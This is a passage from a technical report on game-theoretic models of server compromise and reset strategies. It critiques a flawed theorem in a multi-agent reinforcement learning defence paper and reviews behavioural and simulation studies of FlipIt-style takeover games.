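In the last two cases, cheap resets seem to deter the attacker without any commitment by the defender. Alarms could make this possible in principle. A defender who notices every probe pays for a reset only after a probe, when it has good reason to carry one out. The threat to reset is therefore believable and costs nothing while the attacker stays away (own derivation).

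Missed probes undermine this form of deterrence. If the defender expects no probes, a missed probe doesn't change its belief, and a successful intruder can stay indefinitely. Suppose half of all probes succeed, the defender misses 10% of all probes, and the players discount the future by 5% per step. A probe then earns the attacker at least 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = 1 on average, ten times the highest cost in the simulations (own calculation).

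The deterrence in the simulations may come partly from how the program represents a threshold. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so the defender sometimes resets even at a belief of zero. With a threshold of 0.1 and the flatter of the two curves that Datar and Dujardin show, a defender with that belief resets in 12% of steps (own calculation). These blind resets can deter an attacker without any alarms.

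In the model as first described, probes become more likely to succeed as the attacker learns about the system, but the game that Datar and Dujardin solve uses a constant success probability. They also report only the thresholds, so we can't tell from their results how much of the time the attacker has control.

### When the alarm model is wrong

Every belief depends on an *alarm model*, the assumed probabilities of an alarm on clean and compromised servers. A company can estimate these only from attacks it knows about. Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on the same ten types of intrusion they had used to fit the alarm model, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. They point out that the system's performance depends on the model's accuracy.

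Suppose the company's alarm model fits past attacks, which raised an alarm on 70% of days, but a new kind of attack raises alarms less often and the company keeps using the old probabilities. The table gives ρ for the three rules from the start of this section, still with a 1% chance of a takeover each day (own calculation).

| Rule | New attack raises an alarm on 70% of days | 35% of days | 7% of days, as on a clean server |
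|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reset every 12 days | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Reset after every alarm | 1.4% | 3% | 13% |
| Reset when the belief passes 0.3 | 3% | 7% | 54% |

Against an attack that looks like normal activity, the order of the rules reverses. The threshold rule, previously the cheapest, now costs the company about $165 a day per server, compared with $35 for the blind timetable. Resetting after every alarm does better than the threshold rule only because the frequent false alarms trigger resets that work like blind ones.

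The company also gets no warning that its beliefs are wrong. After a long period without alarms, the probability of compromise under the old model is about 0.5%. If the new attack never raises an alarm, the true probability after 30 days without a reset is 26% (own calculation).

Misjudging the false alarm rate does less damage. If a software update almost triples the rate of alarms on clean servers, to 20% of days, the company following the threshold rule wipes a clean server about every 19 days instead of every 120. This costs an extra $9 a day, and the company can see that it is resetting servers more often.

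Hammar and Stadler plan to have the system keep learning its alarm model while it runs. This would help with changes in false alarms, because clean servers supply new data every day. It would help less with an attack the company has never noticed, because the system would count the intruder's behaviour as normal.

Scheduled resets protect against this failure because they don't use the alarm model. TOLERANCE can include them as a limit on the time between resets, and Hammar and Stadler note that with this limit it never takes longer to reset a compromised node than a system that uses only the same timetable. Adding a blind reset every 30 days to the threshold rule costs the company about $6 a day per server. Against the attack that looks like normal activity, it lowers ρ from 54% to 13% (own calculation). The company can then use alarms to remove familiar intruders quickly, and set the timetable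 by how much compromise it could accept from an attack that its alarms don't recognise.

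## Does a large enough penalty for compromise keep it below full?

The takeover games predict ρ from the cost of each side's moves and the value of control. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) wrongly claims a simpler result for networks defended by learning programs: part of the network stays uncompromised on average if the defenders' penalty for compromise is large enough relative to the attacker's reward. If this were true, a company could keep part of its network uncompromised just by training its defenders with a high enough penalty. The proof fails, and simple counterexamples violate the claimed limit. A weaker theorem holds if the defenders can restore compromised parts, the attacker needs time to retake them, and restoring them is worth the cost.

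### The theorem and its proof

HAMARL, the system in the paper, is meant for industrial networks, such as a factory where small computers called programmable logic controllers run the machines. Each subsystem has its own defender program, which receives only that subsystem's sensor readings and network traffic and can raise an alert, quarantine the subsystem or patch it. A coordinator receives a summary of the whole network and can isolate a segment, patch many subsystems or restart compromised ones in a clean state. Another program acts as the attacker. The defenders, coordinator and attacker all learn by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning.

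Alqithami defines ρ in the same way as the earlier sections, for a network of N subsystems. For every step that a subsystem stays compromised, the defenders lose c and the attacker gains r. The theorem, "Bounded Compromise in Equilibrium", states that ρ is below 1 in the long-run equilibrium if c is sufficiently large relative to r. The proof goes as follows:

1. The attacker wants to compromise as many subsystems as possible, and the defenders can quarantine and patch them.
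2. In equilibrium, the defenders minimise c times the number of compromised subsystems. They therefore respond promptly, and no compromise lasts long.
3. The attacker maximises r times the same number, but the defenders' responses reduce what it gains from further attacks.
4. The attacker's net payoff therefore satisfies rρN − cρN ≤ 0. It follows that ρ ≤ r/c, which is below 1 if c is larger than r.
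5. A potential function, meaning a single quantity that tracks every player's gains, could make the argument formal.

The proof rests on the reasonable idea that the more a compromise hurts the defenders, the more they should be willing to spend on ending it. In the periodic takeover game, too, a higher loss rate lowers ρ.

### Why the inequality gives no limit

The left side of the inequality in step 4 equals (r − c)ρN. If c is at least r, this is zero or negative, so every ρ between 0 and 1 satisfies the inequality, including ρ = 1. If c is smaller than r, only ρ = 0 satisfies it. Taken literally, the inequality would mean that a penalty below r removes all compromise, while a larger one allows any amount of it. To reach ρ ≤ r/c, the proof would need cρ ≤ r, and none of its steps justifies that.

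The inequality also counts the defenders' losses as losses to the attacker. If a company loses $300 a day from a compromised server, the attacker doesn't lose that $300. The attacker loses something only if it pays for its attacks or if the defenders' response ends its control early, and the formula includes neither.

Step 2 has another problem, which is that resets, quarantines and patches cost nothing. A defender who minimises c times the number of compromised subsystems chooses the same strategy whether c is 1 or 1,000, because multiplying every outcome by the same number doesn't change which one is best. The same is true of r for the attacker. So ρ can't depend on r/c in the game as the proof describes it (own derivation).

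The proof also relies on the assumption that defenders respond promptly. In a shorter sketch of the argument, Alqithami writes that the result holds if the defenders "can patch or quarantine effectively", but the theorem doesn't include this condition. If every compromised part has some fixed chance of restoration per step, and a restored part stays clean for at least one step, the two-state model gives a ρ below 1 even without the penalty.

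Even a correct proof that ρ < 1 would guarantee little. Alqithami concludes that the attacker can't hold all subsystems "simultaneously or indefinitely", but ρ < 1 still allows the attacker to hold them all at once most of the time. If all eight subsystems of a factory were compromised for nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, ρ would be 0.9.

### Counterexamples

In the following examples, c is 10 and r is 1, so the claimed limit is 0.1. Attacks are free, so the attacker tries to take every clean part at every step, and each attempt succeeds with probability a = 0.2. Each example is a Nash equilibrium. (All figures are own calculations.)

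Suppose resets are free, but the defenders can reset a part only after detecting the compromise, which they do with probability q = 0.05 per step. The two-state formula then gives ρ = 0.80, as before, which is eight times the claimed limit.

Now suppose the defenders see every compromise and reset the part for free at the next step. Then ρ is still 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would lower the claimed limit to 0.001, but ρ would stay the same because the defenders are already responding as fast as they can.

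Finally, suppose the defenders still see everything, but a reset costs 60. The attacker retakes a part after 5 steps on average, so a reset saves the defenders an average of 5 × 10 = 50, which is less than it costs. The defenders therefore do best never to reset, and ρ = 1 even though the penalty is ten times the attacker's reward.

In the last example, the defenders would start to reset parts if the penalty rose above 12, and ρ would drop from 1 to 0.17, so one could argue that a penalty of 10 isn't "sufficiently large". But this threshold is the reset cost times the attacker's chance of success, 60 × 0.2. It would be the same whether the attacker earned 0.01 or 100 per step, so you can't tell whether the penalty is large enough by comparing c with r. If the defenders can reset only what they detect and they detect nothing, no penalty is large enough.

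### When r/c does limit compromise

The ratio r/c does matter once both sides pay for their moves. In the periodic takeover game with κ at most 1, ρ is κ/2, which is the same as

ρ = (r/c)(kD/kA)/2.

Doubling the penalty halves ρ, in line with the theorem, but so does halving the cost of a reset or doubling the cost of a takeover. When κ is above 1, ρ is still at most κ/2. So in this game, Alqithami's limit of r/c holds whenever a reset costs at most twice as much as a takeover (own derivation). For the ten-server company, r/c is 0.17 and ρ is 0.04. If resets cost $1,200 instead of $200, ρ rises to 0.25, above the limit.

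A company that trains its defenders can also choose the penalty they respond to, and may gain by exaggerating it. Suppose the ten-server company trains a program to act as if a compromised server cost $3,000 a day instead of $300. In the periodic equilibrium, the program still resets each server every 16 days, but the attacker strikes a tenth as often, so ρ falls from 4% to 0.4%. The company's net payoff rises from $275 to $286 a day per server (own derivation). The exaggerated penalty is a commitment, so it works only if the attacker believes it will last.

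Exaggerating the penalty can leave the company worse off when resets are expensive. At $4,800 per reset, a program with the exaggerated penalty would lower ρ from 0.75 to 0.10, but its resets would cost $300 a day and the clean time would be worth only $270. The company would lose $30 a day, whereas it would break even if it gave up on the server (own calculation).

### A repaired theorem

A penalty can limit ρ under three conditions. The theorem and its proof are original to this report. All payoffs are long-run averages.

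- Restoration: the defender has a policy that returns a compromised part to a clean state within D steps on average, whatever the attacker does.
- Time to retake: after each restoration, the attacker needs at least L steps on average to take the part again, even if it holds all the other parts.
- Incentive: the defender minimises its losses from compromise plus its spending on defence, and the policy costs at most w per part per step.

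If the defender follows the policy, then

ρ ≤ D/(D + L).

In any Nash equilibrium, whether or not the defender follows that policy,

ρ ≤ D/(D + L) + w/c.

The first limit holds because each compromised spell lasts at most D steps on average and each clean spell lasts at least L. The second holds because a defender in equilibrium can't gain by switching to the policy. In equilibrium it loses at least cρ per part per step, and under the policy it would lose at most cD/(D + L) + w. So cρ is at most cD/(D + L) + w, and dividing by c gives the limit.

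ρ is therefore below 1 if c is larger than w(D + L)/L. A higher penalty lowers the limit, but never below D/(D + L), which depends on how fast the defender can restore a part and how fast the attacker can retake it. The attacker's reward doesn't affect this result. It matters only when takeovers cost something, because an attacker with little to gain may then wait longer or stay away.

The theorem doesn't require detection, because the policy can be a timetable of blind resets. Suppose the attacker can take a clean server with probability at most 0.2 a day, and the company can reset each server with probability 0.3 a day. Then L is 5 days, D is 3.3 days and w is $60, so ρ is at most 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 in any equilibrium. With a loss of $3,000 a day instead of $300, daily resets would give a limit of 0.23 (own calculation). The true ρ is usually lower, because the formula allows for the defender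 accepting more compromise to save w.

In practice, restoration often fails. HAMARL runs on an extended version of CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft network simulator whose basic defender detects attacks with preset probabilities and reinstalls infected machines. The *Static Defenders* documentation page for C-CyberBattleSim, a related simulator, describes a defender that takes several steps to reinstall a machine. If the intruder has prepared a way back in, it regains control as soon as the machine is online again. L is then close to zero, and no penalty gives a useful limit on compromise.

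The defenders' rewards in HAMARL differ from the theorem's penalty. A subsystem's own defender gets 1 point for a correct detection and loses 1 for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm. If each step of a continuing attack counts as a new detection, a defender earns more by repeatedly raising alerts and leaving the intruder in place than by removing it (own derivation).

The coordinator loses 0.1 points per step for each compromised subsystem, gains 0.2 for uptime and loses 0.01 for downtime. If uptime and downtime count separately for each subsystem and a compromised subsystem counts as up, taking one offline for a step lowers the score by 0.21 points. A one-step restart is then worthwhile only if the subsystem stays clean for more than about two steps afterwards (own calculation).

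### Do the learning programs reach an equilibrium?

The bounded-compromise theorem also relies on the paper's earlier theorem that the programs' learning settles at a local Nash equilibrium, where no program can gain by changing its behaviour slightly. Every program learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the program's behaviour in small steps towards higher reward. Alqithami argues that each program improves against the others' fixed behaviour, and that the steps shrink until no small change would increase any program's reward.

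But the other programs are learning too, so their behaviour changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating other players as part of the environment is correct only if their behaviour is fixed. Otherwise, a change that would have helped against an attacker's earlier behaviour may hurt against its current behaviour.

Even if learning stops, it may stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. For example, a reward of x² has zero slope at x = 0, but a move in either direction would increase it. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, construct games in which gradient-based learners settle at points where at least one player could still gain by changing its strategy. Learners may also never settle. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*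 (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019), simulated players cycle, and the average over the cycle isn't an equilibrium either.

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) gives more favourable results for simpler games, which have finitely many states that every player can see. In these games, any point where no player's reward slopes upward is a Nash equilibrium, and learners that start close enough to certain equilibria are very likely to reach them. These results don't cover HAMARL's programs, which see only part of the network and use neural networks.

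*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence from any starting point for two players with exactly opposed interests. HAMARL's experiment has ten learning programs whose rewards don't add up to zero, so this proof doesn't cover it. For games with more general rewards, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that, if a common conjecture in complexity theory is true, independent learners can't always efficiently find even a weaker kind of equilibrium.

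*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) covers games with a potential function. Step 5 of the proof refers to such a function but doesn't construct it, and there may not be one when resets and takeovers are costly (own derivation). As in the earlier games, frequent resets drive the attacker away, the defender then resets less often, and the attacker returns, which makes frequent resets worthwhile again. Each change benefits the player who makes it, so a potential function would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

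The convergence theorem also doesn't cover the experiment, because it requires learning steps that shrink over time and Alqithami reports a fixed learning rate. The first limit in the repaired theorem avoids these problems because it doesn't need an equilibrium. This limit holds for any defender that keeps following the restoration policy, including one that never learns.

### What the experiment measured

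Alqithami compared HAMARL with a rule-based detection system and with learning defenders that had no coordinator, using a simulated factory with eight subsystems and 64 sensors. The attacker could scan the network, move between subsystems, overload them with traffic or tamper with data. Each method had three runs with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages (own calculation from the paper's results).

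| | Rule-based detection | Learners without coordinator | HAMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive cases detected (recall) | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Mean time to detection | 99 | 500 | 500 |
| Total reward | 281 | 1,423 | 1,405 |

Adding the coordinator made almost no difference, although learning itself made a large one. Alqithami nevertheless writes in the abstract that HAMARL "substantially outperforms" other multi-agent learning methods. The text also gives detection rates above 90%, but recall in the table is about 0.70. In the conclusion, Alqithami claims a shorter time to detection, but in the table HAMARL takes five times as long as the rule-based system. With 24 defenders, HAMARL took about seven times as long to train as the learners without a coordinator.

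Three runs are too few to rank methods that perform so similarly. HAMARL's total reward varied by more than 100 points between seeds but averaged only 18 points below that of the learners without a coordinator. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for learned cyber defence, cites earlier research in which results based on a handful of runs reversed once the researchers accounted for uncertainty.

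The rule-based system is also a very weak opponent. It raised alarms about as often when nothing was wrong as during attacks, so its alarms carried almost no information. Beating it shows that the learners found some pattern in the data but not that they would beat a well-configured detection system.

The detection times are hard to interpret because the paper gives no unit, and they may not be delays. One guess is that "detection time" means the number of the step at which a detection occurred. Detections spread evenly over 1,000 steps would then average about 500 (own calculation), which would explain why the learners' figures all lie between 496 and 503. Detections spread evenly over 200 steps would average about 100, and the rule-based system's accuracy, precision and recall fit a test of exactly 200 cases in every run.

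A version of Alqithami's paper written for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reports very different results for what seems to be the same simulated factory. In that version, the mean time to detection is 18 for HAMARL, 42 for the learners without a coordinator and 87 for the rule-based system. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.88 for HAMARL and 0.71 for the learners without a coordinator. Both score about 0.80 in the June 2025 version, so the size of the coordinator's benefit depends on which version is right. The symposium version also states the bounded-compromise theorem, but its proof doesn't contain the r/c limit.

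Neither version reports ρ, and the detection figures can't replace it. Suppose an attacker takes a clean subsystem with probability 0.2 per step and the defenders reset every subsystem as soon as they detect a compromise. If they detect each compromise with probability 0.70 at every step, ρ is 0.22. If detection instead takes 500 steps on average, ρ is 0.99 (own calculation). The simulation must count the compromised subsystems at every step, because the coordinator's reward depends on that number. Averaging the count over a run and dividing by eight would have given ρ. Testing the claimed limit would also require the attacker's reward per compromised subsystem, which the paper doesn't give.

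## Do people, learning programs and simulated networks behave as the models predict?

HAMARL's experiment did not measure ρ, and few tests of takeover games do. But researchers have paid people to play FlipIt, trained programs to play it, and simulated whole networks under attack. People play much worse than the models assume. Programs find the predicted replies, but only after far more moves than a real contest would allow. Simulated defenders tend to give up when defence is expensive, as the models predict. Estimating ρ for a real company from these results would still require knowing the attacker's costs and rewards, which are hard to measure.

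### People against a regular opponent

Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, paid 310 people to play FlipIt against a computer. They recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person played one practice round and five paid rounds of 20 seconds. In each round, the computer moved at a new regular interval of between one and five seconds. A move cost as much as a player earned from one second of control. When players moved, they learned whether the computer had taken control since their previous move.

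Pay depended on the difference between the player's score and the computer's, and a player who tied every round earned $0.50. The best reply to an opponent that moves at regular intervals is to move right after each of its moves. A player who did this perfectly would have control for the whole round, make as many moves as the computer, and earn $1.50 over the five rounds (own calculation). Players earned $0.58 on average, or about $0.55 according to the paper's separate figures for men and women. The best player earned $1.29.

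A player who ignored the feedback and moved every 1.6 seconds would have earned about $0.65 (own calculation). So the average player, who could see what had happened after each move, earned slightly less than one following a fixed schedule. A player who never moved would have earned about $0.13.

Bad timing explains part of this. A move in the last half second before the computer's next move costs more than it gains, and players who lost money tended to move shortly before the computer instead of shortly after.

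Nochenson and Grossklags also varied what players knew in advance. Players who knew that the computer moved at regular intervals earned about 1.45 cents more per round than players who knew nothing about its strategy. Those who also knew the exact interval and the time of the first move gained no more than that, although they could have worked out all of the computer's moves before the round began. Players who knew everything except the time of the first move gained only about 0.6 cents. They had more information than two groups that did better, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

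Players improved little with practice. For a player of average age, the paper's regression implies that pay rose by about 0.1 cents per round with no information and by 0.7 cents with full information (own calculation).

The computer never reacted to the player, so the experiment tests whether people find a best reply, not whether two people would reach an equilibrium. A 20-second round also tests reaction speed, whereas an administrator choosing between resets every 15 days and every 17 has time to calculate. Nochenson and Grossklags expect people to almost always find the best reply in longer games. They don't report the share of time in control, but if the average player moved as often as the computer, it was about 54% (own calculation).

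*How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (Grossklags and Reitter, 2014) added a second experiment, bringing the total to more than 450 people. In the original version, players could see the history of the game on a timeline. In the new one, they saw only the result of their latest move and had to remember the rest, and they earned less. People who said they enjoyed thinking problems through generally earned more, but in the harder version only once they had some practice. Players with a taste for risk did no worse than others.

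This is a reason for the company to keep a record of past intrusions where administrators can see it. But the evidence is indirect, because different people took part in the two experiments.

### People as attackers

In the takeover games, how well attackers calculate matters at least as much. In *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, Basak, Černý and colleagues had 155 people attack a network of six nodes. In each of five rounds, attacker and defender each chose a node, paid its cost and then saw the other's choice. One node cost 2 points to take and earned 10 per round, so holding it for one round returned five times its cost. Another cost 8 and earned only 4 per round, so the attacker had to hold it for two rounds to break even.

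Each person played three games against a defender that followed a Nash equilibrium strategy and three against one that moved at random. The players also filled in a questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Basak and colleagues grouped the players by personality or by how they had played, and found that the groups attacked differently.

Basak and colleagues then tried to use these differences to design better defences. For each group, they fitted a model of imperfectly rational attackers in which a single number represents how strongly attackers prefer better options. Defences designed for each group with this model were not significantly better. They conclude that richer models of behaviour are needed.

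A company that plans for a perfectly rational attacker may therefore be planning for the wrong kind of attacker, but it has no reliable alternative model yet. The study also differs greatly from real intrusions, because its attackers were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, the games lasted five rounds, and nothing was hidden for longer than one round.

### A program that learns when to move

*QFlip*, from 2019, replaces one player with a learning program. The game runs in short time steps, and the program keeps a table with the estimated value of moving and of waiting in each situation, such as "50 steps since the opponent's last known move". After every step it updates the table using the reward it received. Like some players in van Dijk and colleagues' paper, it finds out when the opponent last moved only when it makes a move itself.

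Against an opponent that moves every 50 steps, the program learns to move right after each of the opponent's moves. This is the predicted best reply, and the paper proves that the program eventually finds it if a move costs less than 50 steps of control and the program ignores future rewards. This reply gives the program control 98% of the time, so ρ is 0.98 if the program is the attacker. With a move cost of 25, the best possible score is 0.48 per step, which is 0.98 for control minus 0.50 for moving.

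However, the program learns slowly. In the simulations, it came close to the best score after 8,000 steps (160 moves by the opponent) if it rarely tried random moves, and after 64,000 steps (1,280 moves) if it often did. Against the ten-server company, which resets a server every 16 days, an attacker learning at this rate would need 7 or 56 years (own calculation), but a person who suspected a regular timetable could discover it from a few observations.

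The program can also get stuck. In one configuration that gave weight to future rewards and never explored at random, 19 of 50 runs stayed clearly below the best score. With more exploration, all 50 came close to it.

An opponent that moves at random gives the program less to exploit. If the opponent moves every 100 steps on average, the best reply is to move at regular intervals, every 53 steps if each move costs 10 steps of control and every 389 steps if each costs 90. The program got close to the best score in all these cases, but at high costs this took up to four million steps. If the program is the attacker, these intervals give a ρ of 0.78 and 0.25. If the defender instead reset the system exactly every 100 steps, ρ would be 0.99 at either cost (own calculation). This supports the advice to randomise resets against an attacker who learns their dates only by taking over.

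A version of the program that tracks both players' last moves also did well against two other kinds of irregular timetable. It scored 15% more against one of them than a strategy by van Dijk and colleagues that is given the exact distribution of gaps between the opponent's moves.

The program's reward for a successful move depends on the opponent's average interval, which the experiments supplied from the known settings, although the paper describes the program as needing no prior information about the opponent. In practice the program would first have to estimate that interval by playing, and each of those moves would use resources.

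The opponent never changes its timetable, so these results, like those with people, concern the best reply rather than the equilibrium. In Datar and Dujardin's more recent simulations, both players learn, but the results give only the thresholds at which they act. Neither study shows whether two learners would settle at the predicted ρ.

### Simulated networks with many possible moves

FlipIt players decide only when to move. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates a network where the attacker also chooses which devices to probe and which software flaws to exploit. The defender can scan for unusual activity, clean devices, update software, block connections, or restore the whole network from a saved copy. Most of these actions interrupt work, and the defender can't directly see which devices are compromised. The scenario is based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against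 US critical infrastructure.

The game is too large to solve exactly, so Lanier and Vorobeychik approximate an equilibrium:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side and simulate every pairing to get a table of payoffs.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of that table.
3. Use reinforcement learning to look for a strategy for each side that does better against this equilibrium.
4. Add the new strategies to the table and repeat.

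The search in the third step rates actions on each device separately and then combines the best ones. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that it can miss an attack that is worthwhile only if it hits two devices together. The result is an equilibrium among the strategies that the search found, so either player might have a better strategy that the search missed.

The table shows the payoffs of three defences against the equilibrium attacker in two tests. In the first, the defender knows all the attacker's exploits. In the second, the attacker also has a *zero-day*, an exploit that the defender doesn't know about.

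| Defence | Attacker's payoff, known exploits | Defender's payoff, known exploits | Attacker's payoff, with zero-day | Defender's payoff, with zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1,328 | −15 | 612 | −32 |
| None | 1,274 | −38 | 954 | −108 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | 840 | −442 | 780 | −1,500 |

With known exploits, the timetable hurts the attacker most, but it costs the defender far more than it saves. The equilibrium defence costs the defender least, but it leaves the attacker slightly better off than no defence. The attacker may benefit because it earns a bonus for each new compromise and can earn another by retaking a device that the defender has cleaned.

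With a zero-day, the equilibrium defence cuts the attacker's payoff by about a third compared with no defence. This is probably due to the low value of work in that test, not the zero-day. Work is worth only a hundredth as much, so the defender loses little by interrupting it.

Lanier and Vorobeychik then varied the costs. As defence became more expensive, the defender used it less, and in extreme cases stopped defending. This matches the periodic takeover game, where a defender with a κ above 1 gains nothing by staying in the contest, and the model of Laszka and colleagues, where the defender gives up if resets cost too much.

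The defender also scanned less when work was more valuable. This is consistent with the takeover games, in which a defender with more to lose defends harder, because in the simulation the defender loses a fixed amount per step for each compromised device, whatever the device's work is worth. More valuable work therefore increases what the defender gives up by defending, but not what it loses from a compromise, which means a higher κ (own derivation). At a company where intruders also stop the work, both would increase, and the defender might not scan less.

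In larger networks, more devices were compromised at each step and the compromise rate was higher. Each scan covered a smaller share of the devices, so the defender scanned less often. This resembles the budget model of Zhang and colleagues, in which a defender with too few resets abandons some parts of the system. The attacker's payoff per device also fell, because the attacker had to search longer for the domain controller, the server that manages access to the other devices.

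These trends are more informative than the levels. The main test had ten devices and lasted 30 steps, which is short for estimating a long-run share. Two fifths of the devices started compromised, and a further five belonged to the attacker throughout, so ρ could never reach zero. An attacker that did nothing still earned 971 against the equilibrium defence, or 73% of what the equilibrium attacker earned (own calculation). Most of the equilibrium attacker's payoff therefore came from the starting conditions, not its actions.

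### When past attacks are a poor guide

A company could test a new defence without game theory by counting how many of the attacks in its records from last year the defence would have stopped. This assumes that attackers would have behaved the same way if the defence had been in place.

In the periodic takeover game, such a replay can greatly underestimate ρ. Suppose the company resets each server every 32 days instead of every 16. If attacks still arrived every 192 days, as in equilibrium, ρ would rise only from 4% to 8%. But the slower schedule makes attacking profitable, so the attacker's best response is to attack about every 23 days, which raises ρ to 65% (own calculation).

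Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, study the same problem for software updates. In their simulated game, defenders can repair only some of the known flaws and commit to a rule for choosing which ones. An attacker sees the rule and decides which exploits are worth developing. Some time after somebody observes an exploit in use, the flaw appears on a public list.

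The defender can follow one of three rules: repair listed flaws first, rank flaws by a severity score available at publication, or rank them by a program's prediction of which ones attackers will exploit. At an intermediate cost of developing exploits, repairing listed flaws first does best in replay, but ranking by severity score does better once the attacker responds. Which rule does better also depends on how many defenders the attacker believes have adopted the new rule. In the simulations, the order changes when the attacker believes that about 43% have adopted it (95% interval: 32% to 54%).

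The prediction program learned from attacks under the old rule, so its predictions become less accurate when defenders act on them and attackers move to other flaws. At another intermediate cost, following the predictions performs best in replay. Once the attacker responds, however, it leads to higher losses than ranking by score, and the difference equals 11.9% of the losses under the old rule. Retraining the program on only the latest round makes the losses swing from round to round. Training on several rounds together reduces the swings, but even after ten rounds of retraining, following the predictions leads to lower losses than ranking by score only where exploits are so expensive that attackers develop few of them.

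The costs and the quality of the scores in this game are invented, so the 43% is not evidence about real software. In real software too, though, a takeover rate measured under one defence may not hold under another. To predict how the rate will change, the company has to know something about the attacker's costs.

### Why dwell times don't give ρ

The most common field data on intrusions are *dwell times*, which measure how long intruders stay before somebody finds them. Farhang and Grossklags's average of 198 days came from a few old cases, but even complete and current dwell times would not be enough to calculate ρ.

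In the two-state model, ρ is S/(S + G), where S is the average length of a compromised spell and G is the average length of a clean one. Dwell times don't measure G, so they can't determine ρ on their own. If compromised spells average 20 days, ρ is 50% when clean spells also average 20 days, and 2% when they average 1,000.

They also give the wrong S, because nobody can report an intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose servers stay clean for 1,000 days on average, and the intrusions that the company discovers last 20 days on average. The others last 1,000 days, until the company replaces the server. (All figures are own calculations.)

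| Share of intrusions never found | Reported average dwell time | True average stay | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 days | 20 days | 2% |
| 5% | 20 days | 69 days | 6% |
| 20% | 20 days | 216 days | 18% |

The company would report the same dwell time in all three cases.

Changes in dwell time can mislead too. Suppose the company finds ten intrusions that lasted 20 days each, then buys a better scanner and discovers two more that had lasted 900 days each. The average dwell time rises to 167 days, although the company has become safer. The average can also fall without any improvement in defence if more attackers encrypt files and demand a ransom, because they reveal themselves when they make the demand.

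Using the median dwell time makes the problem worse. If nine intrusions last 10 days and one lasts 910, the median is 10 days but the average is 100. With clean spells of 1,000 days, using the median would give a ρ of 1% instead of 9%. Dwell time also leaves out the period between discovering an intruder and removing it, which ρ includes.

### What can a company measure?

The defender's own figures are the easiest to get. A company can work out the cost of a reset from working hours and lost service. The loss rate is harder to estimate, since the damage from copied secrets may be noticed only years later or never.

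A company can estimate the detection probability by hiring testers to break in at known times and counting how many of the break-ins its staff notice. Hammar and Stadler's test of TOLERANCE used known intrusions similarly. Such an estimate applies only to methods the testers know and use. Attackers who choose their methods to avoid detection will probably be noticed less often.

There are no good measurements of the attacker's costs and rewards. Prices on criminal markets for stolen passwords or access to a company's network give some idea of the takeover cost. But the models need the cost of retaking a server after a reset, which may be much lower because the attacker already knows the network. Ransom payments give some idea of the rewards of extortion, but not of what a server is worth to a spy. A company also rarely knows whether the attacker can see its resets, though in the deterrence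 model it must reset twice as often if the attacker can.

These gaps matter because ρ is sensitive to them. If a takeover costs $40 instead of $400, the company's ρ in the periodic game is 42% instead of 4% (own calculation). A tenfold error in the attacker's reward rate has the same effect. A company that doesn't know either figure to within a factor of ten can't use the formula to tell whether its problem is small or very large.

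A company may do better to measure ρ directly by having specialists examine servers picked at random. If they examine 100 servers in a large fleet and find no intruder, ρ is below 3% with 95% confidence, provided that they never miss one. If they miss 30% of intruders, the limit rises to about 4%. With only ten clean results, the limit is 26%, or 37% with the same rate of misses (own calculation). A company with only ten servers can repeat the examination, but doing so a week later adds little, because specialists who miss an intruder once may keep missing it, as in Pham and Cid's game.
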